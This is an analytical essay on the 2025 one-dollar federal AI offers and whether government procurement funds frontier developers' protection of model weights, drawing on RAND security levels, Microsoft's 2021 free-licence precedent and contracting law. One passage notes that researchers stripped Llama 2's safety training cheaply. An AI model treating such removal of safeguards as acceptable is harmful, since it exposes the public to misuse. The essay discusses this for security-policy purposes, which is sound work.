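# One-dollar AI deals with the US government, and whether procurement pays for AI security

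## How a government purchase could pay for AI security: the idea before August 2025

In 2025 several companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, offered those models to US federal agencies for a dollar or less per agency. The companies made these offers through OneGov, a programme in which the General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, negotiates one set of prices and terms for all agencies. Sales at that price are a difficult test of a common idea in AI policy, that government purchases help pay for the security of the companies behind the models. People had reached this idea through several lines of reasoning but seldom spelled it out.

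### Model weights, and why a state might steal them

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Training produces model weights, the numbers that the model has learned, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model. A thief avoids the cost of development, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts at hundreds of millions of dollars for a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private. A rival state may have motives beyond saving money. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* warns that stolen models could strengthen China's military as well as its economy.

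Stolen weights also come without dependable safeguards. In a February 2024 talk, Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research and once worked on security at Anthropic, said his group had removed the safety training from Llama 2, a Meta model with public weights, for a few hundred dollars. He also noted that the United States spent more than $50 billion on the F-35 fighter's intellectual property alone, and China still obtained many of the plans, partly by breaking into less secure companies in the supply chain.

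As of December 2025 there was no confirmed public case of weight theft, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But Ladish pointed out that most state attacks never come to light, and he expected that some thefts from AI companies had already happened.

Weight security means the measures that keep a model's weights from being stolen. It is separate from protecting the data customers type into the model, and a developer can spend heavily on one while neglecting the other.

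### RAND's five levels and the price of the top ones

The usual measure of AI security comes from RAND, a US research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker each should withstand. Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct lines of attack in it.

| Level | Attacker the defences should stop |
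|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | The most capable states, in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, when the target is a top priority |

Ladish guessed in early 2024 that most developers were between SL2 and SL3. Two years later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* placed them broadly at SL3. The Institute for Progress (2025), an innovation policy think tank in Washington, wrote in March 2025 that no AI training data centre had reached SL4.

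Cost estimates for the upper levels are rough. Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's whole budget, but warned that he had no well-calibrated figure. He also cited RAND's suggestion that some of the necessary research might take five years. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the Institute for Progress, Nevo proposed government-owned SL5 data centres that private partners would help run, and estimated that they would need tens of billions of dollars in funding. Nobody had built such a facility, so these estimates could not be checked against actual costs.

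Besides costing money, AI security slows researchers down by walling off information and restricting access. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the first revision of such a standard, aims to keep that loss small and calls for rules "productivity-optimised" for AI development.

### The case for paying through procurement

In early 2025 the White House asked the public what should go into its AI Action Plan, and several groups responded by asking for help with developers' security. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, asked the government in its *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025) to work with leading developers on their information security. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2025), wanted the top laboratories hardened against foreign espionage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments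 in response to the OSTP's Request for Information* (2025) proposed that the government support the preparatory work for SL5, so that a developer could put it in place within one to three months of deciding to, but leave that decision to the developer. The institute also suggested limited antitrust exemptions so that competitors could solve their common security problems together and more cheaply.

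*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) summarises the developers' own requests. Anthropic sought stronger security protocols, faster security clearances for AI staff and 50 gigawatts of additional power by 2027, while OpenAI proposed voluntary partnerships in which it would build custom models for national security. Both companies were asking for cooperation, and OpenAI's proposal was close to a sale, but neither request amounts to a claim that contract revenue would pay for guarding the weights.

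The Institute for Progress's submission gives the plainest economic reasoning for that claim. The institute argued that developers are racing one another, and that a company that spends enough to keep out China's best state-backed hackers risks falling behind those that don't. The public would bear much of the harm from a theft, so the market supplies too little security. The institute proposed that government speed up permits and unlock power-plant financing for very large data centres in return for security commitments, which would make strong security "a sensible commercial decision". A purchasing agency could offer contracts in return for the same commitments.

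For *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, RAND researchers Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and held 17 interviews between January and March 2025. They found that some schemes make companies that meet the standard eligible for government contracts, and the prospect of that business helps them justify the investment. One of the schemes they sketched for AI would extend FedRAMP, the federal programme that authorises cloud services to handle government data. A developer selling to agencies would need a FedRAMP-AI authorisation at one of three tiers. The Low tier would correspond to SL1–3, Moderate to SL4, and High, for Secret and Top Secret data, to SL5. An outside assessor would test the developer's security, and the programme office could later suspend or revoke the authorisation. In January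 2025, *AI Governance through Markets* had made the general point that suppliers change their behaviour to win lucrative government contracts.

Together, these writers make a better case than any of them makes alone. A stolen frontier model would harm people who have no say in the developer's budget, and the first company to pay for protection puts itself at a competitive disadvantage. The federal government is responsible for those people's security and is also a customer, so it can attach conditions to its purchases under existing acquisition rules, without a new law. There are also few enough frontier developers for officials to work closely with each one. If the contracts are large enough, a developer that invests in security gains business instead of falling behind its competitors.

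The most direct version of the proposal came after the one-dollar offers, in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The paper lists purchase commitments tied to verified security levels as one way of sharing costs. It draws on interviews and a workshop with experts from industry, government and civil society, who ranked public-private security partnerships sixth in importance among the field's priorities. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to developers and governments, and they disclose that the company could profit from the recommendations.

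### Four channels from a contract to a security budget

"Procurement pays for security" can mean four things, which differ in who bears the cost and how firmly the money is tied to security.

With direct reimbursement, the government pays for security itself, which some types of federal contract allow. It can also provide help in kind. The National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency already test defence contractors' systems free of charge, as Mitch and colleagues note, and the Institute for Progress wanted similar assistance for AI data centres, including personnel screening and security design. This channel best suits measures that "individual companies cannot justify commercially", as Gekker and colleagues put it.

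In a purchase commitment, the government promises to buy a product later if it meets a specification, and the seller invests now because of that promise. The Institute for Progress recommended such commitments for interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. For a secure data centre, the promise would have to be large enough to cover the investment and firm enough for the developer or its lenders to rely on over several years. Nevo's essay includes a related but more modest idea, in which small secure prototype sites would run sensitive work for government clients.

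A security requirement makes the seller pay for security. The seller must meet a standard to win the contract, or to bid for it at all, and decides whether the business is worth the cost. Mitch and colleagues' FedRAMP scheme works this way, as does a May 2026 proposal in which ARI urged the administration to withhold contracts from developers whose models fail a security review (Reuters, *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*, 2026).

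A purchasing requirement affects only companies that want to sell to the government. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that some frontier developers sell nothing to government agencies. Mitch and colleagues add that very strict rules could drive away the companies that do, one reason they rate the approach as offering only medium security. They also point out that developers can currently sell to agencies through approved cloud services without applying all the controls to their own internal development environments. Those environments may well hold copies of the weights, so a seller can meet the rules for protecting government data without making its weights any safer.

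The remaining channel is surplus, the profit from an ordinary sale. Many people probably mean this when they say that government business supports a developer's security, and it is the easiest channel to check with arithmetic.

### One sale at $100 and one near zero

Suppose an agency pays a developer $100 for a year's use of a model. Running the model for that agency costs the developer $70 in computing and support. Meeting the agency's rules, with their audits, paperwork and controls on government data, costs another $10. Both sums are incremental costs: the developer spends them because of this customer and would otherwise have kept the money. The price minus the incremental cost is the contribution:

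$100 − ($70 + $10) = $20

Only the $20 contribution can help pay for anything else. The developer could spend it on weight security, but it could equally spend it on chips, salaries or payouts to shareholders, and nothing in the sale requires it to choose security. The $10 for compliance protects the customer's data. If some of that $10 also bought better protection for the weights, the improvement would result from the compliance requirement, and the contribution would still be $20.

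Now let the price fall to almost nothing while the costs stay the same:

$0 − ($70 + $10) = −$80

The developer loses $80, so the transfer now goes from the developer to the government. A thousand such sales lose $80,000, whereas a thousand sales at the full price would have contributed $20,000. The developer may have good reasons to accept the loss, such as the hope of later sales at a profitable price, but until those sales happen there is no surplus to spend.

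Even a healthy contribution can be small compared with the cost of security. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year prototype agreement with a ceiling of $200 million, according to Tillipman's *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026). Google, OpenAI and xAI received awards of up to the same amount, which Reason, a libertarian magazine, called "corporate welfare". If Anthropic collected the full $200 million and kept a fifth of it after costs, as in the example, the contribution would be $40 million. That is 0.2 per cent of a $20 billion programme, and $20 billion is the low end of "tens of billions". The contribution could pay for many security engineers, but not for Nevo's data centres.

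### The test of additional spending

A purchase subsidizes security only if it causes the developer to spend more on weight security than it would have without the purchase, and only the extra spending counts as a subsidy.

The difference is hard to show because money inside a company is interchangeable. Suppose a developer already plans to spend $50 million on weight security. It wins a contract that contributes $20 million, announces that all of it will go to protecting the weights, and then moves $20 million of its own money from security to computing. Its accounts truthfully record $20 million of government revenue spent on security, but total security spending is still $50 million, so the contract has in effect paid for computing and the additional security spending is zero. If the developer had instead raised its security budget to $55 million because of the contract, the additional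 spending would be $5 million, however the accountants labeled the revenue.

Likewise, an $80 loss on a cheap sale comes out of the company's general funds, so it doesn't necessarily reduce the security team's budget.

An outsider sees at most one of the two amounts, because nobody observes what the developer would have spent without the contract. Even actual plans can be unclear. AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracks developers' safety practices, calls Anthropic's security planning opaque. What a developer would spend without the contract can also change for reasons unrelated to government. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank on national security, notes that how developers choose to make money may raise or lower their customers' demand for security.

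People disagree about how much developers would have done anyway. War on the Rocks reports that advocates of light regulation commonly believe companies already have strong incentives to act responsibly. Mitch and colleagues set out a similar argument, that developers want to protect valuable intellectual property and have the money and skill to do it, but reply that these incentives may not be enough against the most capable states. If companies' incentives are already strong, government money mostly replaces private spending and adds little to the total.

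Ladish thought that commercial incentives might get companies to SL3, and a few of them to SL4, but very probably not to SL5. If he was right, a contract that pays for SL3 measures buys something the developer already had reason to buy for itself. Spending on SL5 is much more likely to buy security the developer would not otherwise have paid for, because hardly any developer would pursue SL5 for commercial reasons alone. The most convincing evidence of a subsidy would therefore be a contract that pays towards a named level the developer has not reached, followed by protections the developer had not already planned.

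## Free and below-cost offers to government before the AI deals

Long before the AI deals, companies sold to the government at a loss in the hope of profitable sales later. The closest precedent is Microsoft's 2021 offer of free security software to federal agencies. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, investigated the offer three years later and interviewed eight former Microsoft employees who had worked on it.

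### Microsoft's free security upgrades

The offer followed a series of cyberattacks linked to Russia, China and Iran. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in late 2020, Russian state hackers used a flaw in a Microsoft product to steal sensitive documents from agencies including the National Nuclear Security Administration. Many federal employees then had a Microsoft licence called the G3. Microsoft's advanced security tools came only with the G5, whose retail price was nearly 60 per cent higher, so many agencies lacked features that might have alerted them to the break-in. At a hearing in February 2021, a congressman asked Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, whether security was a profit centre. Smith replied that everything Microsoft did, apart from its philanthropy, was meant to earn a return.

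The White House wanted Microsoft to include the advanced tools in the government's existing licences. An executive told ProPublica that the company would not consider giving them away permanently, and Smith's team came up with what looked like a compromise. At a White House summit in August 2021, the chief executive, Satya Nadella, pledged $150 million in technical services, which Microsoft said it would provide immediately. Agencies could also have the G5 security features free for up to a year. The services were largely consultants who would install the features and train staff.

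Earlier in 2021, Microsoft had announced a free one-year trial of Advanced Audit, a tool for detecting and investigating attacks, but fewer agencies took it up than the company wanted. Microsoft had learned that a free product was not enough, because installing new software and retraining people is still a nuisance. This time the consultants would do that work from desks inside the agencies, which former salespeople said would make the upgrades "sticky".

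The former employees said the sales teams expected few agencies to undo all this when the free period ended. Three people who had worked in sales said a vice president asked his staff to forecast which customers would then start paying. "It was explicit that this was the end game," one former sales leader told ProPublica. The teams also advised agencies to save money by dropping competitors' security products, which the G5 had made redundant. And they hoped the upgrades would draw agencies towards other products on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, which charges customers for the storage and computing they use.

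The plan worked. Former salespeople said every Defense Department customer that had accepted the offer, including all the military branches, began paying for the G5 at renewal in 2022 and 2023. Many civilian agencies did the same. At retail prices, an agency that had spent $100 on G3 licences would spend nearly $160 on the G5. Two security companies, Trellix and Proofpoint, told ProPublica they lost federal business as a result.

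Microsoft disputes this motive and says its "sole goal" was to answer an urgent request from the administration while foreign states were attacking federal agencies. It also says that the offer cost it a significant amount with no guarantee of renewals, that agencies were free to use other suppliers, and that they kept the upgrades because they performed well. John Sherman, the Defense Department's chief information officer at the time, likewise said the department went ahead because it knew the product worked.

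Most of the former employees spoke anonymously, and one who gave his name, Karan Sondhi, now works for Trellix. Their accounts of the plan agree with one another, but the renewals alone don't prove lock-in (difficulty in leaving a supplier), since customers also renew products they like. Better evidence comes from a 2024 document that ProPublica described in a follow-up article. The agency that runs the Defense Department's IT was giving Microsoft a $5.2 million order for new services without the usual competition, on the grounds that changing supplier would take additional time, effort and money.

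Here Microsoft used the security product itself as a loss leader, selling it below cost to win later sales. Agencies got better protection for their own data, first free and then at a higher price. The signs are discouraging on whether Microsoft put any of the new revenue into protecting its own systems. In 2023, while the Defense Department was moving to paid licences, Chinese hackers exploited Microsoft's security lapses to get into the email accounts of senior US officials. The federal board that investigated blamed a series of avoidable errors and pressed the company to overhaul its security culture. Microsoft might have spent even less on security without its federal business, but that business, though large and profitable, did not guarantee good security at the company.

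### How a loss leader earns its money back

The agency in the earlier example costs a developer $80 a year to serve. The developer gives it the first year free and loses $80. By the end of the year, the staff know the product and have built their routines around it. Moving to another supplier would now cost the agency $90 in retraining, data transfer and disruption, which is its switching cost. A rival sells an equally good product for $100 a year.

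If the agency leaves, its second year costs $100 + $90 = $190. It will therefore pay its present supplier anything up to $190 to stay. At that price the second year contributes $190 − $80 = $110, and over the two years the developer makes:

−$80 + $110 = $30

The free year makes sense only if the agency would not have bought the product otherwise. If the agency had been willing to pay $100 from the start, the developer would have earned $20 in the first year instead of losing $80, and would have had the same hold over the agency in the second. Microsoft's salespeople had been trying for years to move agencies up to the G5, but officials had balked at the price because they already got some of the same tools from other suppliers.

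After two years, the agency has paid $190, slightly less than the rival's $200. If it renews for a third year at $190, its total rises to $380, against $300 for the rival. The agency can avoid this by planning several years ahead, because it would pay the $90 switching cost only once. Switching would cost $300 + $90 = $390 over the next three years, or $130 a year, so the agency should refuse to pay more than that on average. If it looks only at next year's budget, it will keep paying $190.

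Fairly small changes turn the developer's gain into a loss:

| Situation in year two | Highest price the developer can charge | Developer's result over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Rival charges $100, switching costs $90 | $190 | $30 gain |
| Switching costs only $20 | $120 | $40 loss |
| Rival offers a free year of its own | $90 | $70 loss |
| The first contract fixed the second-year price at $100 | $100 | $60 loss |

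Rivals can also spoil the plan earlier, by making the same free offer in the first year. The agency can then try several products side by side, and because its staff get used to all of them, it can still leave any one of them easily. Some customers may decide that they can do without the product. The developer loses $80 on each free trial and makes $110 on each renewal, so it needs about 73 per cent of its trial customers to renew at the full $190 to break even.

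Microsoft had an advantage on most of these points. Its consultants made the upgrades harder to remove, and any extra spending on Azure would help repay the cost of the free year. Its security competitors mostly sold separate tools, and a typical G5 upgrade could replace products from half a dozen of them, according to Sondhi. He also thought none of them had the capital to give so much away before billing the customer.

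### The buying-in rule

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook that agencies follow when they buy things, calls one form of this strategy "buying-in". Its *3.501-1 Definition* describes this as making an offer below expected costs in the hope of recovering the loss later. The seller may expect to increase the contract amount after winning, for instance through unnecessary or overpriced changes to the work, or to receive follow-on contracts at "artificially high prices".

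Whether a low price counts as buying-in also depends on what the seller expects to happen next. A developer that gives its product away for a year and then expects to charge $190 while its rival charges $100 comes close to the second form of buying-in. If it instead expects its costs to fall and plans to make a normal profit at $100, it is investing in a customer, though its first-year offer looks the same to an outsider.

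The rule places duties on the contracting officer, the official who awards and manages the contract, but does not forbid or penalise buying-in. The current text, in *FAR Overhaul*, warns that buying-in may reduce competition or lead to poor performance. The officer must take appropriate action to keep the seller from recovering its losses through the pricing of contract changes, or of follow-on contracts "subject to cost analysis". The government should also seek a price commitment for as much of the programme as is practical. It can ask for a single price covering several years, or include options in the first contract to buy more later at agreed prices.

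The price commitment is the stronger protection for an agency buying software. The rule relies on cost analysis, in which officials examine the seller's own costs. For commercial products, officials generally compare the price with what others charge or pay instead, so a high renewal price may never undergo cost analysis. An option agreed at the outset doesn't need it. In the example, an option for the second year at $100 turns the developer's $30 gain into a $60 loss, and a developer that was counting on lock-in would probably refuse to sign it. The agency could learn something from that refusal about the renewal price to expect.

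The buying-in rule is still at 3.501 after a rewrite of the whole regulation, which President Trump ordered in April 2025. Koses (2025), in *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 3*, instructed GSA's contracting staff to switch from the codified text to the rewritten one on 3 November 2025. The first one-dollar AI offers came before that date, but both versions define buying-in in the same words. In June 2026 the council that maintains the regulation proposed making the rewrite permanent. *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the changes to this part as mainly stylistic. Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law, has since applied the rule to the OneGov deals.

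### Why a very low bid is usually lawful

A company that loses a contract to a suspiciously cheap competitor can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress and rules on disputes over contract awards. But a protest based on price alone is unlikely to succeed. In *Protest of Possible Award Under Navy IFB* (1984), a firm argued that its competitors had bid too little to do the work. GAO dismissed the protest because a below-cost bid is not a legal basis for challenging an award. In another decision, GAO stated that such an offer "is not illegal".

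The lowest bid can be far below the next one. Jackson Kelly's *Offerors Deemed Responsible by Agency Can Bid at Below Cost* describes a concrete work contract for which the lowest bid was about $20.5 million and the next lowest about $36.4 million. The second bidder protested that nobody offering such a low price could be a responsible contractor, meaning one with the ability and resources to do the job. GAO rejected the argument because the agency had to judge whether the bidder could perform, and a below-cost price did not decide that.

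GAO reasons that under a fixed-price contract the government pays the agreed sum whatever the work costs, so a seller that bids too low loses its own money. GAO relied on this when a losing bidder complained about a competitor's discount, in a case summarised in PubKGroup's *Solicitation Stated Agency Would Consider Price in Evaluating Technical Risk*. The taxpayer gets the work for less, and the agency doesn't need to know whether the seller is unusually efficient, is hoping for later business or has miscalculated. A ban on below-cost bids would require officials to estimate every bidder's costs, and would often protect the more expensive supplier.

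An exception is a price realism evaluation, in which the agency checks whether a price is too low for the work it has described. But according to SmallGovCon, a blog on government contracting, GAO held in 2016 that in a fixed-price competition an agency may reject a price as too low only if it said in its invitation to bidders that it would do this check.

The price can even be zero, or less. Lieberman, a contracting consultant, describes a company that offered to run a travel office for nothing in the first period and to pay the government a rebate in each later one. GAO found that the offer bound the company to do the work. A contract also needs consideration, meaning each side must receive something of value, and GAO has been lenient about this too. Inside Government Contracts' *No Cost Contract Award Is No Problem According to GAO* (2015) covers a free contract that the Department of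 Housing and Urban Development awarded to Elation. The work would put Elation's services in front of more than 6,000 users nationwide, and the company said the visibility and the savings on marketing were worth more than the cost of the work. GAO accepted those benefits as sufficient consideration.

By the same reasoning, a one-cent or one-dollar bid is lawful if the seller can perform and has bound itself to do so. The publicity a developer gets from such a deal may satisfy contract law, but it doesn't provide the money to pay security engineers.

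### Free services and gifts

The law is stricter about work done for the government without any contract. In the nineteenth century, federal officials often made commitments that Congress had not funded, and Congress responded with the Antideficiency Act. One part of it, now 31 U.S.C. 1342, limits when agencies can accept voluntary services, because a supposed volunteer might later send a bill that Congress had never agreed to pay.

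Ward & Berry's *ASBCA Rejects Contractor's $24 Million Claim for "Gratis" Performance* describes one such bill, from a company that ran a job-search website the Army promoted to its personnel. The company later claimed that the Army owed it for years of support. A contract appeals board rejected the claim, finding that both sides may have expected a future contract but had never concluded one.

Since 1947, GAO has allowed agencies to accept "gratuitous services" if the giver agrees in writing and in advance to waive payment. GAO's *Department of the Treasury--Acceptance of Voluntary Services* (2014) found that the Treasury had broken the law by accepting unpaid help from four people without such agreements.

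A formal no-cost contract also avoids the restriction. GAO's *General Services Administration* (2003) approved GSA's plan to use real estate brokers at no cost to the government, because services under a formal contract are not voluntary services. GAO's *No-Cost Contracts for Event Planning Services* (2007) approved a conference-planning contract under which the planner would recover its costs from exhibitors, sponsors and attendees. Agencies have used similar contracts for ferry transport and recruits' haircuts.

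GAO noted in guidance on these contracts that the restriction covers only services. But a separate general rule, which GAO has also set out, bars an agency from accepting gifts of goods or services for its own use unless a statute allows it. The rule keeps agencies from using donations to get around the spending limits Congress sets.

In 2021, Microsoft provided the consultants under gratuitous services agreements and treated the free software as a "100% discount" on licences that agencies already had under contract. James Nagle, a lawyer and former Army contracting official, told ProPublica that the arrangement might still break the FAR's ban on officials accepting anything of value from a company seeking their business. He compared it to a carmaker lending an agency a fleet for a year in the hope of a sale, but said he knew of no case that had applied the ban in this way. Christopher Sagers,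 an antitrust scholar, thought Microsoft might have illegally shut out competitors by entrenching its product before they had a chance to bid. Microsoft replied that it had designed the offer to avoid antitrust problems.

Nagle's and Sagers's objections concern what happens after the free period, which GAO's decisions on low bids do little to address. Bidders file protests when an agency is choosing a supplier, and a free year looks like a bargain then. Tillipman told ProPublica that the government should consider restricting free IT services, because they let an agency skip one competition and then tie it to the same supplier in the next.

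Government policy was moving the other way by early 2025. That February, SpaceX sent the Federal Aviation Administration 4,000 Starlink satellite internet terminals at no charge. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then suggested on a podcast that a "gratis" supplier should not have to go through the whole process of becoming a government vendor. The AI companies did not need such an exemption, because an agency that pays a dollar under a contract is making a purchase. The limits on gifts and voluntary services are therefore much less of an obstacle, and GAO's decisions on low bids leave a competitor little room to object to the price.

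## The one-dollar offers of 2025 and the failed legal challenge

GSA launched OneGov in April 2025 to get the whole federal government to buy software as one customer. Until then, agencies had bought it separately, mostly through resellers, and often paid different prices for the same product. At the launch, GSA promised to deal directly with software makers. It had recently obtained a temporary 71 per cent cut in the price of Google Workspace, Google's office software, and wanted more deals like it.

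Most of the offers that followed were large but ordinary discounts. In *OneGov IT*, its online guide to the programme, GSA advertises savings of 70 to 90 per cent on software from companies such as Adobe and Salesforce. After a discount of that size, a seller with low incremental costs can still cover them and have money left towards its fixed costs. The AI companies went much further and charged a nominal price, too low to cover any meaningful part of the cost.

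### Five offers in fifteen weeks

On 5 August 2025, GSA announced that agencies could buy OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini through its Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts (known as schedule contracts), each with a price list from which agencies order. The next day GSA announced the first nominal price, which gave any participating agency ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version for large organisations, for $1 for one year. Josh Gruenbaum, who runs GSA's purchasing arm, encouraged other American AI companies to follow OpenAI's lead.

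The old price was $191 per user per year. A GSA spokesperson told the Washington Examiner (*GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*) that an agency with 1,000 users would previously have paid $191,000 and would now pay $1 for the same version. An agency with 5,000 users would also pay $1, instead of $955,000. These figures exaggerate the revenue OpenAI gave up, since few agencies would have bought a licence for every employee at $191. But even with a 70 per cent discount, an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $57,300, or about $57 per user.

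Anthropic followed with its own $1 offer on 12 August. OpenAI's offer was for the executive branch, but GSA said Anthropic's was for all three branches, including members of Congress and the courts if those branches approved. Anthropic's offer covered Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government, the version meant for sensitive but unclassified work. Anthropic also promised technical support to help agencies adopt Claude.

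On 21 August Google offered Gemini for Government for 47 cents. The package included search across an agency's own information, image and video generation, agents (programs that carry out tasks for the user), and tools for employees to build their own agents (GSA 2025). On 25 September xAI offered agencies its Grok models for 18 months for 42 cents, with help from xAI engineers. GSA (2025) promoted this as the lowest price and longest term so far.

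On 19 November, GSA (2025) announced an agreement with Perplexity at 25 cents, less than the other four companies had charged. Perplexity is best known for its AI search service, and its product runs models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as its own, so it matters less than the other four to the question of who pays to protect frontier models.

| Product | Announced in 2025 | Price per agency | Term as announced | Eligible buyers |
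|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise (OpenAI) | 6 August | $1 | One year | Executive branch |
| Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government (Anthropic) | 12 August | $1 | Up to one year | Civilian executive agencies, Congress, the courts |
| Gemini for Government (Google) | 21 August | $0.47 | Through 2026 | Federal agencies |
| Grok for Government (xAI) | 25 September | $0.42 | 18 months, to March 2027 | Federal agencies |
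| Enterprise Pro for Government (Perplexity) | 19 November | $0.25 | 18 months | Federal agencies |

An agency that accepted all five offers would have owed $3.14. A hundred such agencies would have owed $314 in total, less than the old price of two ChatGPT licences.

Some of the terms changed after the offers were announced. GSA later gave 30 September 2026 as the end date for Google's offer, but by late November 2026 *Buy SI*, GSA's price list for federal buyers, showed the offer running until February 2027. The list still showed the 2025 prices for xAI and Perplexity, but discounted metered prices had replaced the one-dollar offers from OpenAI and Anthropic.

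### One dollar per agency, not per user

Some later press reports give the price as $1 per user. At that price, an agency with 5,000 users would pay $5,000 instead of $1.

The price of ChatGPT was clearly $1 per agency. GSA's announcement, its later list of agreements and OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025) all give it in those words, and the spokesperson's example of 1,000 or 5,000 users rules out any other reading.

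GSA published two different prices for Claude. It announced "Access for $1 Per Agency", but its online list of agreements in May 2026 gave the price as "$1 per User", which may be where the press reports got that figure. The list was probably wrong, because Carahsoft, the reseller through which agencies bought Claude, described the offer as "Priced per organization" in its *OneGov Initiative* and used nearly the same wording in an earlier purchase guide, *GSA OneGov Initiative*.

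Neither price would have funded much. Even at $1 per user, the agency with 5,000 users would have paid about 0.5 per cent of what ChatGPT used to cost it.

### Microsoft and Meta

GSA also announced AI agreements with Microsoft and Meta that September, and news coverage often groups them with the others. They worked differently.

On 2 September, GSA (2025) announced that Microsoft would make its Copilot assistant free for up to 12 months, but only for customers with the paid G5 licence. Microsoft had moved many agencies to the G5 after its free security offer of 2021, and its *Accelerating AI adoption for the US government* (2025) put the number of existing G5 users in the millions. Agencies still on the cheaper G3 could get 70 per cent off the cost of upgrading to the G5, according to GSA's list.

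Microsoft also agreed to discounts for later years, lasting up to 36 months on some products, so an agency that accepted the free year could learn something about what it would pay afterwards. The agreement as a whole could still have been profitable for Microsoft from the first day, because the $3.1 billion GSA estimated in first-year savings came from discounts on products with substantial prices, such as cloud computing and office software.

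Meta sold nothing under its arrangement with GSA of 22 September. Its Llama models have public weights, which agencies could already download at no charge. GSA (2025) described its own part as "backend work", checking that Llama met federal requirements so that each agency would not have to. Meta's *Accelerating AI Adoption Across the Federal Government* (2025) stressed that agencies could build on the models for free, though an agency running Llama itself would need to supply or rent the computers. The arrangement has no bearing on weight security because the weights are already public.

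### A new line in an old price list

The OpenAI and Anthropic offers, announced as partnerships and agreements, were legally changes to an existing contract. According to *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), GAO's decision in the later legal challenge (B-423826), Carahsoft held a schedule contract through which it resold the products of more than 300 companies. GSA added ChatGPT to that contract in June 2024 and later introduced the $1 price through modification PS-1153, which revised the price list.

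Claude had a much shorter history there. GSA added it in July 2025 and introduced the $1 price through modification PS-1178, according to GAO's companion decision, *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), B-423827. GSA did not hold a new competition in either case to let other AI suppliers bid against the offer. It also did not need to ask one developer to beat another's offer, because agencies could order from all of them.

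Agencies paid Carahsoft, a reseller, for ChatGPT and Claude, even though the programme was supposed to deal directly with manufacturers. GSA says it intentionally ran many of the early limited-time offers through resellers while agencies and companies adapted, and that it will move more of them to direct contracts over time. Perplexity's was the first AI offer to come directly from the company.

None of the announcements committed an agency to order anything, unlike the purchase commitments that some security researchers have proposed. OpenAI and Anthropic had their products listed at $1 and then had to persuade agencies to order them.

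### How an agency ordered

To get ChatGPT, an agency's chief information officer, chief AI officer or another representative first contacted GSA's customer service centre or OpenAI. The agency then asked Carahsoft for a quote and placed an order on the schedule contract, using a product code Carahsoft had set up for the promotion. The agency's security staff also had to approve the product for use.

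Slalom, a consulting firm that trains ChatGPT users, told agencies that they could instead go through USAi, GSA's own platform for trying out AI models. An agency that chose this route signed an agreement with GSA and accepted GSA's security approval. Executive agencies ordered Claude from the schedule, while Congress and the courts had to use their own contracts.

Carahsoft's purchase guide for ChatGPT contains terms that the announcements left out. The promotional period ran from 14 August 2025 to 30 September 2026, and every customer's access ended on the same day, so an agency that joined at the start got more than a year and one that joined in June 2026 got about four months. Carahsoft would not "true up" customers, meaning it would not count their users partway through and bill for the extra ones. Subscriptions would not renew automatically, so an agency that forgot to cancel would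 not end up in a full-price contract.

Agencies got less for their dollar than the announcements might suggest. OpenAI included unlimited use of its advanced models and features for only 60 days. After that, agencies could buy more use in packs of credits, which the guide lists as an add-on. Basic training was free, and agencies could buy training programmes lasting five weeks to a year from Slalom and Boston Consulting Group. They could also buy a support package with a dedicated OpenAI manager. GSA had advertised access to Anthropic's "frontier models", but Anthropic's promotion included only its Haiku and Sonnet models, not Opus, its most capable line at the time.

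These extras were the only way a $1 customer could have brought OpenAI ordinary revenue during the promotion. An agency that used up its 60 days and then bought credits was paying for what it used, and OpenAI could have earned more from those sales than the usage cost it. Training fees were less useful to OpenAI because at least some of them went to its partners.

### The reasons GSA and the companies gave

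GSA presented every offer as a way of carrying out the White House's AI Action Plan, which called for federal agencies to adopt AI quickly. Its officials talked about productivity, savings for taxpayers and American leadership in AI. When Gruenbaum announced Google's offer, he gave the more specific reason that agencies would have several suppliers to choose from.

The companies mostly said they wanted public servants to have good tools. OpenAI cited a Pennsylvania pilot in which state employees using ChatGPT saved an average of about 95 minutes a day on routine tasks. Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, said the government "shouldn't have to choose between capability and affordability". These reasons are compatible with a commercial motive, since a company that believes its product saves people that much time will also expect them to pay for it once they have tried it.

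The reasons given for the deals did not include weight security, which is the protection of the models themselves from theft. Neither GSA nor the companies suggested that the deals would help pay for it, and prices this low would have contributed almost nothing. The announcements often mention security, but in the sense of protecting the agency's data. OpenAI, for instance, promised not to train its models on what federal employees typed into ChatGPT.

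### The commercial reasons others inferred

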